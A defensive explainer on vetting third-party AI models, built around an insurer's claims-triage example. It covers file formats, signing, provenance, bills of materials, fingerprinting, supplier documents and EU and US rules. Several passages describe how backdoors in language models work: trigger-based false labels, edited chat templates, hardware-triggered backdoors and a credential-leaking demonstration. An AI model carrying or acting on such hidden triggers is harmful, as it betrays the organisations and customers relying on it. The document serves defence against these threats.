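# Vetting third-party AI models in shared enterprise systems when source and training data cannot be inspected

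## The components, the threats and what cannot be inspected

A third-party model is an AI model built or modified by someone other than the organisation that runs it or relies on it. Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use such models to sort documents, answer customers and write software, often on the same machines that hold payroll and customer records. Vetting a third-party model means finding out what it could do to those systems and records, both before it goes into service and while it runs. This differs from vetting ordinary software because the organisation seldom sees the training data or the training code, and sometimes does not have the model's files.

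Suppose an insurer runs payroll and a customer database on its own cluster, a group of linked servers that share work. It has to decide whether to add a claims-triage model from an outside supplier. The model would read 10,000 claims a day and give each claim one of eight labels, such as "pay without review", "send to an adjuster" or "possible fraud". The supplier made the model by training a published language model further on insurance claims. It delivered the result as a folder of files but kept the training claims and the training program.

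### What arrives with a model

The insurer's folder is a model artefact, meaning the files received. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), a paper on how institutions admit outside software and data, lists weights, configuration, tokenizer files, custom code, datasets and deployment instructions among the things a model repository can contain. These include both inert data and programs.

| Part | What it does | Data or program |
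|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training, which determine its behaviour | Data, though some file formats can carry code alongside |
| Configuration | Records the model's structure and settings | Usually data |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units the model processes | Usually data, sometimes with code |
| Chat template | Wraps each input in the fixed wording and markers the model expects | A small program |
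| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights that adjust the model for a task | Data, with the same caution as for weights |
| Loading code | Builds the model in memory from the files | Program |
| Serving program | Takes in requests and returns the model's answers | Program, often from yet another source |

The smaller components deserve as much attention as the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an adapter can change what a model does while the base weights stay as published. A tokenizer can change how text reaches the model. The chat template is even easier to overlook. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that someone who edits the template and passes the files on can add hidden behaviour without changing the weights. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, stores the template and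 the weights in a single file. An insurer that compared only the weights with the supplier's original would find that they matched and would miss the edited template.

Developers have a legitimate reason to ship programs with their models. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, so a configuration file could describe them completely. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that newer designs often contain parts that no standard library includes, so the developer ships Python code that defines how to apply the weights. Once the user gives permission, the loading library runs that code automatically, with the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. Custom code is common; Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories that contain it across five model-sharing platforms.

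Formats also differ in how much they store. Some hold only weights and require the user to supply the program, while others restore a complete model in one step. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested formats and settings advertised as secure and concluded that the choice of file format cannot guarantee safe loading.

An organisation that rents a model receives none of this. It gets a network address and an access key.

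### Why weights are harder to review than source code

People can read source code. If a claims program contained a rule that paid every claim from one repair garage, the rule would be written somewhere in the code, and a reviewer who read the whole program could find it, although reviewers miss things and programmers can disguise such rules.

The same rule has no such form in a model's weights. Even a small language model consists of several billion numbers, which training adjusts together until the outputs improve. No single number has to correspond to the garage. Someone who has the file can see every value in it but may still have to run the model to find out what label a claim will get. Researchers have tools that analyse weights and the internal activity they produce, and these recover some structure, but nothing close to a line-by-line reading.

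The location of a hidden rule matters a lot to the insurer because a rule trained into the weights leaves no text for a reviewer to read, as there would be in a suspicious chat template.

### Three levels of access

What an examiner can learn about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by the access each one needs.

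At the lowest level of access, the examiner can only send queries and study the answers. This allows testing with test sets and manual or automated attempts to provoke bad outputs. Casper and colleagues judge it unreliable for finding backdoors, because testers cannot try every possible input and have to guess which ones matter. For example, a claim form with ten fields and twenty possible entries in each allows about ten trillion different claims. At 10,000 claims a day, the insurer's model would take about 2.8 million years to process them all.

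An examiner who holds the weights can also observe the model's internal activity. Gradients, which measure how a small change in one quantity would change the output, can guide the search for inputs that cause trouble, and further training can bring out dormant abilities. The examiner can also keep a copy of the weights and check later that the model in service is still the same one.

The third level adds the training data and code. The examiner can then look for causes, for instance by searching the data for planted examples or checking how the supplier chose and labelled its claims. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box" and distinguish it from access to the weights, since a supplier may hand over documents but withhold the model.

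The common terms "black box", "grey box" and "white box" can mislead a buyer. Casper and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean access to a model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also includes the training data and the pipeline that produced the model. It places the typical enterprise that deploys a third-party model in the grey box, with logs, prompts and records of the model's actions but without weights or training data. A contract that promises "white-box access" could therefore mean either thing, so an insurer is better off naming the items it wants.

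### Three arrangements and what each one hides

A model is hardest to notice when it is built into a product the organisation already uses. The insurer's claims software might gain an automatic triage feature in a routine update. The insurer sees the feature's results and whatever logs the product keeps, but it may not know which model the feature uses, who trained it, or whether the supplier has recently replaced it.

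With a hosted interface, the insurer knows that it is using a model and which provider runs it. It sends a claim to the provider's address and gets a label back. The weights, template and training data are hidden, as is much of what the provider does with the claims, which contain customers' personal details. The insurer also has to rely on the provider to announce changes.

The third arrangement is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, on the organisation's own cluster. The insurer can fix the version, examine every file and cut off the network, so that the model itself has no means of sending claims anywhere. In exchange, the insurer takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports from guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 that closed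 models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and monitoring, whereas open weights often arrive as bare files.

Organizations that have a model's weights seldom have its training data or code. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how the developer carried out pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the best of them met ten. None met the criterion for access to training code, and only one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets. A failed criterion shows only that the documentation is insufficient, but an examiner still lacks the missing information.

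Wider counts show similar gaps in disclosure. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, declared a training dataset in their metadata. Most of those models have few users, so the figure is weak evidence about the popular ones. Disclosure is more common when models are weighted by downloads, but it has declined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

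Where a model runs does not determine what its user can inspect. A supplier can deliver a sealed package that runs on the insurer's servers and answers queries while keeping the weights encrypted. The insurer in the example can inspect more because it has readable files, but it still lacks the training data and source code.

### Four threats

People use "malicious model" for dangers that have little in common. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) separates several mechanisms that can cause the same data loss but leave different evidence and need different remedies. Four threats are worth distinguishing for the insurer.

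Malicious code in the model's files is conventional malware. It can run as soon as the insurer loads the model and then attack payroll or the customer database, even if the model labels every claim correctly. The insurer defends itself by examining the files, refusing formats that can contain programs, and loading the model in isolation, where it can affect the rest of the cluster only through permitted channels.

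A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, activates it. Suppose the triage model labels claims accurately, except that it labels any claim naming a certain repair garage "pay without review". The garage's name is the trigger, and the false label is the hidden behaviour. If an insurer tested the model on 50,000 old claims and none mentioned the garage, the model would appear excellent and the backdoor would go unnoticed.

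Matsuoka puts the definition in mathematical form. Let T be a condition that depends on the current input, the surrounding environment, any stored memory and the software around the model. The system's actions follow a malicious pattern when T = 1 and a benign one when T = 0. The attacker wants the malicious pattern to succeed when T = 1, the model to stay useful when T = 0, and accidental activations to be rare. The hidden rule is therefore separate from the trigger. The garage's name has no effect on a clean model, and a backdoored model may never receive its trigger.

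Triggers can be ordinary text as well as odd strings of characters. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that a trigger may be a rare phrase, a customer's name or a future date. ProjectDiscovery had built such a model to see what it would take. Its *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes the demonstration, in which a small model working through a coding agent leaked a project's credentials as soon as the trigger phrase appeared. The trigger can also lie outside the text. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a backdoor that responds to the type of machine running the model. Since the insurer cannot find such a rule by inspecting the weights, its defences are tests, which may miss the trigger, and limits on what a false label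 can cause.

A compromised or careless supplier is a different kind of threat because it involves people and their systems. Bad code or a backdoor can arrive through such a supplier. Siddiq and colleagues distinguish a developer who publishes harmful code on purpose, an honest maintainer whose account an attacker has taken over, and a contributor who leaves passwords or unsafe commands in the files through ignorance. The supply chain may also include more parties than the one the buyer pays. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models, and any of them could introduce a fault.

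Even the central distributor can suffer a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion into part of the company's production systems that began with a malicious dataset. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but customers without an independent record of what a downloaded file should contain had to take its word for that. A supplier can also do harm with a clean model. A hosted provider can keep the claims that customers send, or store them badly, without any backdoor. The insurer needs contract terms, a trustworthy record of the model's origin, and some way to notice changes to guard against this threat.

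The last threat involves no attacker. A model may be harmless and still unfit for the task, perhaps because the supplier trained it on motor claims and the insurer mostly insures houses against flooding. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), a government guide to supply-chain risks, includes low-quality and biased data and marks the entry "not an intentional attack". Isolation doesn't help, because a perfectly confined model that mislabels 5% of claims still gets 500 wrong every day. Ordinary testing on the insurer's own past claims does work well, because an unfit model's mistakes show up on ordinary claims.

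### What the insurer would want to know before admitting the model

The Australian Signals Directorate attaches a key question to each risk in its guide, for example how an organisation verifies that nobody has compromised a saved model. A similar list for the triage model includes some questions the insurer can answer on its own cluster and others it must ask the supplier. There may be no one who can answer the question about untested conditions, since a supplier that built on a published model cannot interpret the weights it inherited either.

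- Which model is this, exactly, and do the files match the ones the supplier released?
- Who trained the original model, and who has altered it since?
- What data went into it, who could have tampered with that data, and does it resemble the insurer's own claims?
- Which files contain programs, and what do those programs do when the model loads?
- Does the model behave differently under some condition that nobody has tested?
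- How often does it choose the wrong label, and for which kinds of claim?
- What can the model and its serving program reach: payroll, the customer database, the internet?
- What can a false label set in motion before a person looks at it?
- Does the supplier receive anything back, such as claims, logs or error reports?
- Who can change the model after admission, and how would the insurer find out?

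## Establishing which model was received and where it came from

The insurer now has a folder of files and wants to establish the model's identity, provenance and good behaviour. Identity means that the files are byte for byte the ones the supplier released. Provenance is the record of who made them, from what, and how they reached the insurer. Good behaviour means that the model labels claims correctly and does nothing harmful. Each needs its own evidence, because a perfect copy of a backdoored model passes an identity check, and a model of unknown origin may label every claim correctly.

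### Why provenance comes before testing

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance on open-weight models. Markovic reports that the guidance sorts the risks into five categories, including cybersecurity and bias, and 30 narrower types. For models that someone may have altered on the way to the user, Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice is to "establish provenance before behavior" because, they reason, no amount of testing "establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

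A test result applies only to the file the tester ran. Suppose the supplier checked its model for unsafe behaviour, and the insurer then downloaded a copy that an intermediary had trained further. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that further training, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. The insurer's accuracy test would give the expected result and would not reveal that the supplier had run its safety tests on a different file. Comparing the two files would show that they differ.

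Suppose that nobody altered the files and the supplier is honest, but someone had slipped false examples into its training claims. The model learned the repair-garage backdoor from them. The supplier, unaware of this, signs the model, and the insurer verifies the signature. Every check succeeds because the files are exactly what the supplier meant to release, and the garage still gets its money. Provenance helps only afterwards, when the insurer knows whom to call, the supplier can warn everyone else who has the same files, and both can look for the bad data.

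The advice also combines identity and provenance, which the insurer can separate. It can establish the identity of an unsigned model itself by recording exactly which files arrived, testing those files and running no others. Its own test results then apply to a known model. It still can't use anyone else's evidence, such as the supplier's evaluations, because it can't show that they concern the same files. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, which fits this case well. The insurer therefore has to establish identity before testing, and how much it can rely on other people's testing depends on provenance.

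### Hashing, signing and verifying

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated number, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The insurer can therefore check whether two model files are identical by comparing their hashes.

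A hash on the supplier's download page gives little protection against an intruder, who could replace both the file and the hash. Digital signatures address this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact content.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has turned these methods into a standard format for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of a model's files. For the triage model, the process would run as follows:

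1. The supplier's signing program hashes every file in the folder. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, it writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest.
2. The program signs the manifest with the supplier's private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.
3. The insurer's verification program hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.
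4. It checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.
5. It compares the signer's identity with the one that the insurer expected.

An edited chat template would fail at step 3, even if the weights were untouched. Step 5 is easier to neglect. The format accepts keys and certificates that people create for themselves, so an attacker could replace the whole folder and sign it with their own key, and the signature would be mathematically valid. The insurer therefore has to learn the expected signer's identity from somewhere other than the download, such as the contract. IBM's instructions for its Granite models require the user to specify both the email address that should have signed the model and the login service that verifies that address. IBM still calls the feature experimental. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue.

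Developers who sign models with a long-lived private key have to protect it, because anyone who steals it can sign as its owner. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, describes its alternative in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The developer or automated training system proves its identity through a login service and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a record of signing events. An insider who released a model in the company's name would leave an entry in the log, but the company would notice only if it monitored the log. The log also lets users verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

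All of this depends on digital signatures, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the types in common use, so organisations are now replacing them. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, two standards for signatures designed to resist such attacks. An insurer that keeps models for years should record which algorithm each signature uses and expect to need new ones.

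### When compression breaks the link

A signature covers one exact set of bytes. Every later change requires new hashes and a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out. The most common change is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines the gap between the full-precision weights that developers sign and the quantised files that many users run, which usually come from a third party. The third party can sign its file, but the signature establishes only who produced it. Someone who planted a backdoor during compression could also sign the result validly.

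An independent check would repeat the compression and compare the hashes. Similar checks have worked for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai cite rebuild tests in which over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, came out identical. They also examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in the GGUF format, and 198 contained a usable model file. None of the 198 recorded everything their check required. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were obtainable, and only the record of the software version and build environment was missing.

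The build environment can change the compressed file because it affects rounding. Depending on how the compression program was built, a processor may compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, or in two operations and round twice. The program searches for the scale that best fits each small block of weights. When two scales fit almost equally well, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and that changes the stored bytes. Two honest people can therefore produce different files from the same weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

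Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. Using only the details on the model pages, they matched one file. When they added the rounding setting and the precision used for each group of weights, they matched seven on a standard x86 processor. Suppliers could easily publish both details. Calibration data, which guides the compression, is harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights (tensors). A supplier therefore has to provide the original calibration file.

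Accepting small differences would weaken the check, because Liu and Tsai's statistical test for telling tampering from rounding missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match shows only that the compression was faithful, so any backdoor in the original weights will also be in the rebuilt file. An insurer that holds the full-precision weights can avoid most of these problems by doing the compression itself, then signing and testing the compressed model.

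### Build attestations and an admission gate

A model signature identifies the files and who signed them, but not how the files were made. A build attestation, which is a signed statement about how an artefact was produced, is meant to supply that information. The open project in-toto defines a format for statements that identify an artefact by its hash and attach claims about it. Another open project, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), specifies what a claim about a build should contain, including the system that ran the build and the inputs it used. SLSA also grades builds by level. The lowest level requires only that a record exists, while the highest requires a hardened build service to produce the record so that the people who start a build cannot easily forge it.

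*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that applies these ideas to models. A supplier would attach training claims covering the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of the training run. Release claims would cover the artefact's identity, file formats, embedded code, scan results, evaluations and the permissions the model needs. The gate would check the claims and scan the files, then allow, quarantine or block the model and record why.

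In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model arrives without a signer's identity and in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines it and lists what would fix the problem, such as a safer format or a signature. If a trial load in isolation then triggers unexpected network traffic, the gate blocks the model. The gate can quarantine models as well as refuse them because Tan and colleagues do not assume that every honest supplier can produce signed claims. Their paper sets out a plan for evaluating the gate but has no results yet.

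The gate can check some claims directly and has to take others on trust.

| Claim | What the gate can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| These are the released files | Hashes and signature | That the signer kept control of its key or account |
| The files contain no unsafe format or undeclared code | The files themselves | That the scanner recognises every disguise |
| The model passed certain evaluations | The results, if it can rerun the tests | Otherwise, that the supplier ran them properly |
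| The model needs no internet access | Whether it works with the network cut off | Nothing, as long as the network stays cut off |
| The supplier trained it on these data | That the signed list is unaltered | That training used those data and no others |
| The supplier used this code and these settings | That the signed record is unaltered | That the record describes the run that produced these weights |

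The claims about training matter most for ruling out a backdoor, but they are also the claims the gate is least able to check. A signature on a list of training data prevents later changes to the list and makes the supplier answerable for it, but cannot show that the list was complete. The insurer could in principle repeat the training, but it would need the data, the code and a great deal of computing power, and small differences in hardware would usually produce different weights anyway. Tan and colleagues accept that subtle backdoors can get past their checks and recommend restricting the permissions of admitted models.

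### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which lets an organisation find out quickly whether it uses a library with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. If researchers found a backdoor in a published base model, an insurer with good records could search them for every model derived from it.

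The two main formats for a bill of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, where a supplier can describe the model's data, performance and limitations. A separate "pedigree" section can record the model's ancestors. SPDX, maintained under the Linux Foundation, has separate profiles for AI systems and datasets and can express links such as "trained on" between them. For the triage model, the most useful entries are the hashes of the files and the exact version of the base model. Without a hash, the insurer cannot tie the bill to the files in its folder.

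Public documentation often provides little information for an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated a CycloneDX bill from public information for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads.

| Field | What it would tell the insurer | Bills with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Which release this is | 100% |
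| Supplier | Whom to ask | Almost 100% |
| Licence | Whether commercial use is allowed | 73% |
| Datasets | What the model learned from | 39% |
| Hyperparameters | How the developer set up training | 25% |
| Domain | Which field the model is meant for | 4 bills |
| Compliance with standards | Which standards the model meets | None |

The bills scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none scored above 69. The fields that identify a model were nearly always present, but the section on its data, limitations and evaluation was about 20% complete. The score counts any entry in a field without testing whether it is true, so it can overstate how much accurate information a bill contains. However, Erfan and colleagues generated the bills themselves. A supplier might know much more than it publishes and could provide it if a contract required it to.

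Some systems generate a bill of materials during training. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a research system that does this and signs the result, which includes hashes of the data and details of the environment. AICert goes further by tying the training settings and dataset hashes to proof from the hardware. Such systems make it harder for a supplier to write a convenient account afterwards, but they have to be in place before training starts, so they cannot help with a model that already exists.

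### Lineage fingerprinting

When documents are missing or doubtful, the model itself may contain evidence of its origin. Lineage fingerprinting compares two models to estimate whether one was derived from the other. This matters to the insurer because a backdoor in a base model can survive further training by a supplier that is unaware of it.

The company name on a model is a poor guide to which model it was built from. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, looked at NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Some started from weights that NVIDIA trained itself, others from Meta's Llama, and others from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA documented this publicly, but a buyer who read only the company name would miss it.

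Chang and colleagues checked two kinds of fingerprint against the documented cases. Cisco's method compares patterns in the models' weights. VAIL's method runs each model on fixed inputs and summarises how its outputs respond. For every Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family.

| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of nearest models, Cisco | Qwen share of nearest models, VAIL |
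|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the documented order, and chance is very unlikely to explain that. But the averages are a much weaker guide to any single model. With Cisco's method, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both among the models with Qwen weights and among those with NVIDIA's own weights. With VAIL's method, at least one documented descendant of Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. Models can also resemble each other because they learned from similar data or from the same "teacher" model. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a fingerprint as a reason to investigate, and require official documents, verification of the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) or authoritative outside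 analysis before they call two models related.

They also warn against using a model's ancestry to judge whether a foreign company can read the insurer's claims. That depends on who hosts and updates the model. A Qwen model running on the insurer's own cluster need not give Alibaba any access.

Extensive further training or removing parts of a model can blur fingerprints based on its weights, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). *SELF* (2025) describes attacks on fingerprints based on behaviour, in which someone crafts inputs to falsely claim an unrelated model as their own. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most methods set their threshold for a match by experience, without a statistical guarantee.

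Direct comparisons between two models can still be quite accurate. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested a method that needs only a model's answers, which it sorts into a limited set of decisions so that differences in wording matter less. Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of the unrelated ones.

Given those rates, the insurer would do best to compare the triage model with the one base model that the supplier declared. It could compare the two models' answers or, since it holds the files, their weights. A related pair is about 88 times as likely to match as an unrelated one, so a match would strongly support the supplier's account. A failure to match would need an explanation, though the test misses about one related pair in eight. Searching for an undeclared ancestor is much less reliable. If the insurer compared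 its model with 200 candidates and one was the real ancestor, it would have an 88% chance of finding that ancestor but should also expect about two false matches. Roughly seven in ten of the matches from such searches would be wrong.

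## What suppliers disclose and what buyers can require

The insurer can find out which model the supplier started from by comparing the triage model with its declared base, but it has to rely on other people's statements to learn what the supplier trained the model on, who tested it, and what will happen if someone later finds a fault. Suppliers volunteer some of these statements, the law requires others, and the insurer can require more by contract.

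The strength of a supplier's document as evidence depends on who produced it, what they examined, and whether they examined the model the insurer will run. The last point is easy to miss because even an honest supplier may retrain its model after the evaluation, so that the results apply only to the earlier version.

### What each kind of document is worth

| Document | Who produces it | What they examined | Does it cover the exact version? |
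|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | One model, on tests the developer chose | Only if the developer names the version and updates the card |
| System card | The developer | A model together with its safeguards | Usually one release, without later changes |
| Training-data summary | The developer | Broad categories and main sources of data | It may cover several versions at once |
| Questionnaire | The supplier's staff | Whatever the buyer asked about | Only if the question names the version |
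| SOC 2 report | An independent accounting firm | The company's security controls | No |
| Outside evaluation | A tester from outside the supplier | The model's behaviour on chosen tests | Yes, if the tester recorded the version and settings |
| Audit under a contract | The buyer or someone it appoints | The records and systems the contract opens | Yes, if the contract says so |

A model card briefly describes what a model is for, how the developer tested it and where it performs badly. The developer has an interest in making the model look good, but the card still commits it to statements that a buyer can check. If the card reports 94% accuracy on motor insurance claims and an insurer measures 81% on its own claims, the model may be less accurate on that insurer's claims than on the developer's test data, or the card may be wrong.

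Training-data summaries help buyers judge whether a model suits their purpose and raises legal concerns, for example by showing whether it learned from medical records or scraped websites. They are far too coarse to reveal a few hundred planted examples. Questionnaires are more useful when they ask for specific evidence. Almost every supplier will answer yes to "Do you protect your training data?", but a request for the names of everyone who could change the training claims, with the access log, is harder to answer carelessly. Buyers can rely more on the answers if the contract makes the supplier liable for false ones.

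Buyers misread SOC 2 reports more often than any other document. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always included, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The auditor might check that departing staff lose their passwords and that someone reviews code changes, but does not examine the model's weights. The report can also leave out the cluster where the supplier trains its models, so the insurer should read the system description before the auditor's opinion. Good controls make tampering less likely, but a supplier with a flawless report could still have trained its model on poisoned claims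 data.

Outside evaluations examine the model more directly. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), discussed below, describes how the US military handles new versions of Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic. Before each version goes into use, the cloud providers and the Department test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise the tests. The tests are therefore independent of the supplier and apply to the version that will be used, but they cover only the situations the testers thought of.

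A buyer with a right to audit can inspect the training data and code, which no test of the model reveals. But an auditor who reads only a sample of the data can easily miss planted examples. If the supplier trained on a million claims, 250 of them planted, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have a 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000, or about 22%, chance of drawing at least one planted claim, and would still have to recognise it. An audit is better at showing who could have changed the data, and whether the supplier kept the records needed to find out if anyone did.

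### What European law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to give documentation to "downstream providers", the companies that build such models into their own AI systems. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities, limitations, architecture, licence and acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers may protect trade secrets. They must also publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

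In the triage example, little of this documentation may reach the insurer, which is the final buyer. The developer of the published base model must provide documentation to the triage supplier, which built on that model, but the insurer buys a finished product and has no direct claim to that documentation. A model that only sorts insurance claims is probably not general-purpose, so the supplier may not have to produce such documentation of its own. The insurer can, however, require the supplier to pass on what it received. If the insurer had built the triage system itself, it would be the downstream provider and could ask the developer directly.

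The Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain technical documentation and downstream information duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights*. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It also does not cover downloadable models whose licences restrict who may use them or for what, because the Act does not count these as open-source.

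The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It puts the duty on the buyer, so an insurer must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and ensure that they contain the terms listed in Article 30. Every contract must describe the service, state where the provider will process data, and provide for help during incidents, the return of data and termination. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also give the insurer and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit, require notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and provide for an orderly exit.

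Regulation 2024/1773, which accompanies DORA, lets financial firms use certificates and third-party audit reports for critical functions but forbids them to rely on these alone over time. A SOC 2 report therefore can't permanently replace the insurer's own checks. However, DORA's contract rules cover technology services in general and do not mention training data or model versions. A supplier could comply with a standard DORA clause and still argue that the insurer has no right to see the training claims, so the insurer should name those claims in the contract.

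### What US bank regulators expect

US bank regulators address models that buyers can't inspect more directly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary. It says a bank should still understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, have the model validated internally or externally, and compare its results with actual outcomes. Where a bank can't study how a model was built, the guidance suggests alternatives such as benchmarking it against other models. A bank that must use a model before validation is complete can limit its use or monitor it more closely.

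The guidance has limited force and scope. According to its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it replaces guidance from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It would cover a conventional statistical model for triaging claims. It is less clear whether it covers a language model that picks one of eight labels, since that model may use generative technology for an ordinary classification task. The guidance does not bind an insurer in either case, but its advice on comparing predictions with outcomes is useful for both kinds of model.

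### Contract terms that stand in for inspection

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, published an unusually detailed draft clause on AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Within 30 days of a contract award, contractors would have had to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract. They would also have had to supply existing documentation, such as system cards, on request. The government would not have received weights or training data and would have relied instead on continuing contractual duties, many of which a private buyer could copy.

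**Notice of changes.** Under the draft, the contractor would have to make "reasonable effort" to let the government try a new major version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before withdrawing the old one. If a change materially increases bias or weakens safeguards, the contractor would separately have to give notice within seven days of *identifying* it. The government could therefore use a worse model for weeks before the contractor noticed, and for another week before the contractor had to report it. An insurer would do better to require notice before any change to the weights, chat template, filters or settings, so that the supplier does not decide which changes matter.

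**Version pinning** means that the supplier keeps serving one named version until an agreed date. GSA's draft provides for an overlap between versions but does not let the customer keep the old one. A hosted provider may also send different requests to different models. The draft would require the system to report this routing, which would help an insurer identify the model that labelled a disputed claim. An insurer that runs its own copy can pin the version by hash. With a hosted model, it has to rely on the provider's promise and on its own monitoring, which may not detect every change.

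**Incident reporting.** The draft would require contractors to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours, provide daily updates after that, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. It takes its definition of an incident from federal information security law, which focuses on harm to information and systems. A supplier that discovers someone planted false claims in its training data two years ago might dispute whether that counts. The insurer's contract should state that it does, and that the duty to report extends to faults discovered in the base model.

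**Named subcontractors.** The draft makes the contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system, and requires 30 days' notice before a new one joins. This could include a base model's developer, even if it has no contract with the contractor. For the triage model, a list of subcontractors should name the base model's developer, whoever compressed the model and any company that labelled the training claims. A bill of materials can record the same supply chain.

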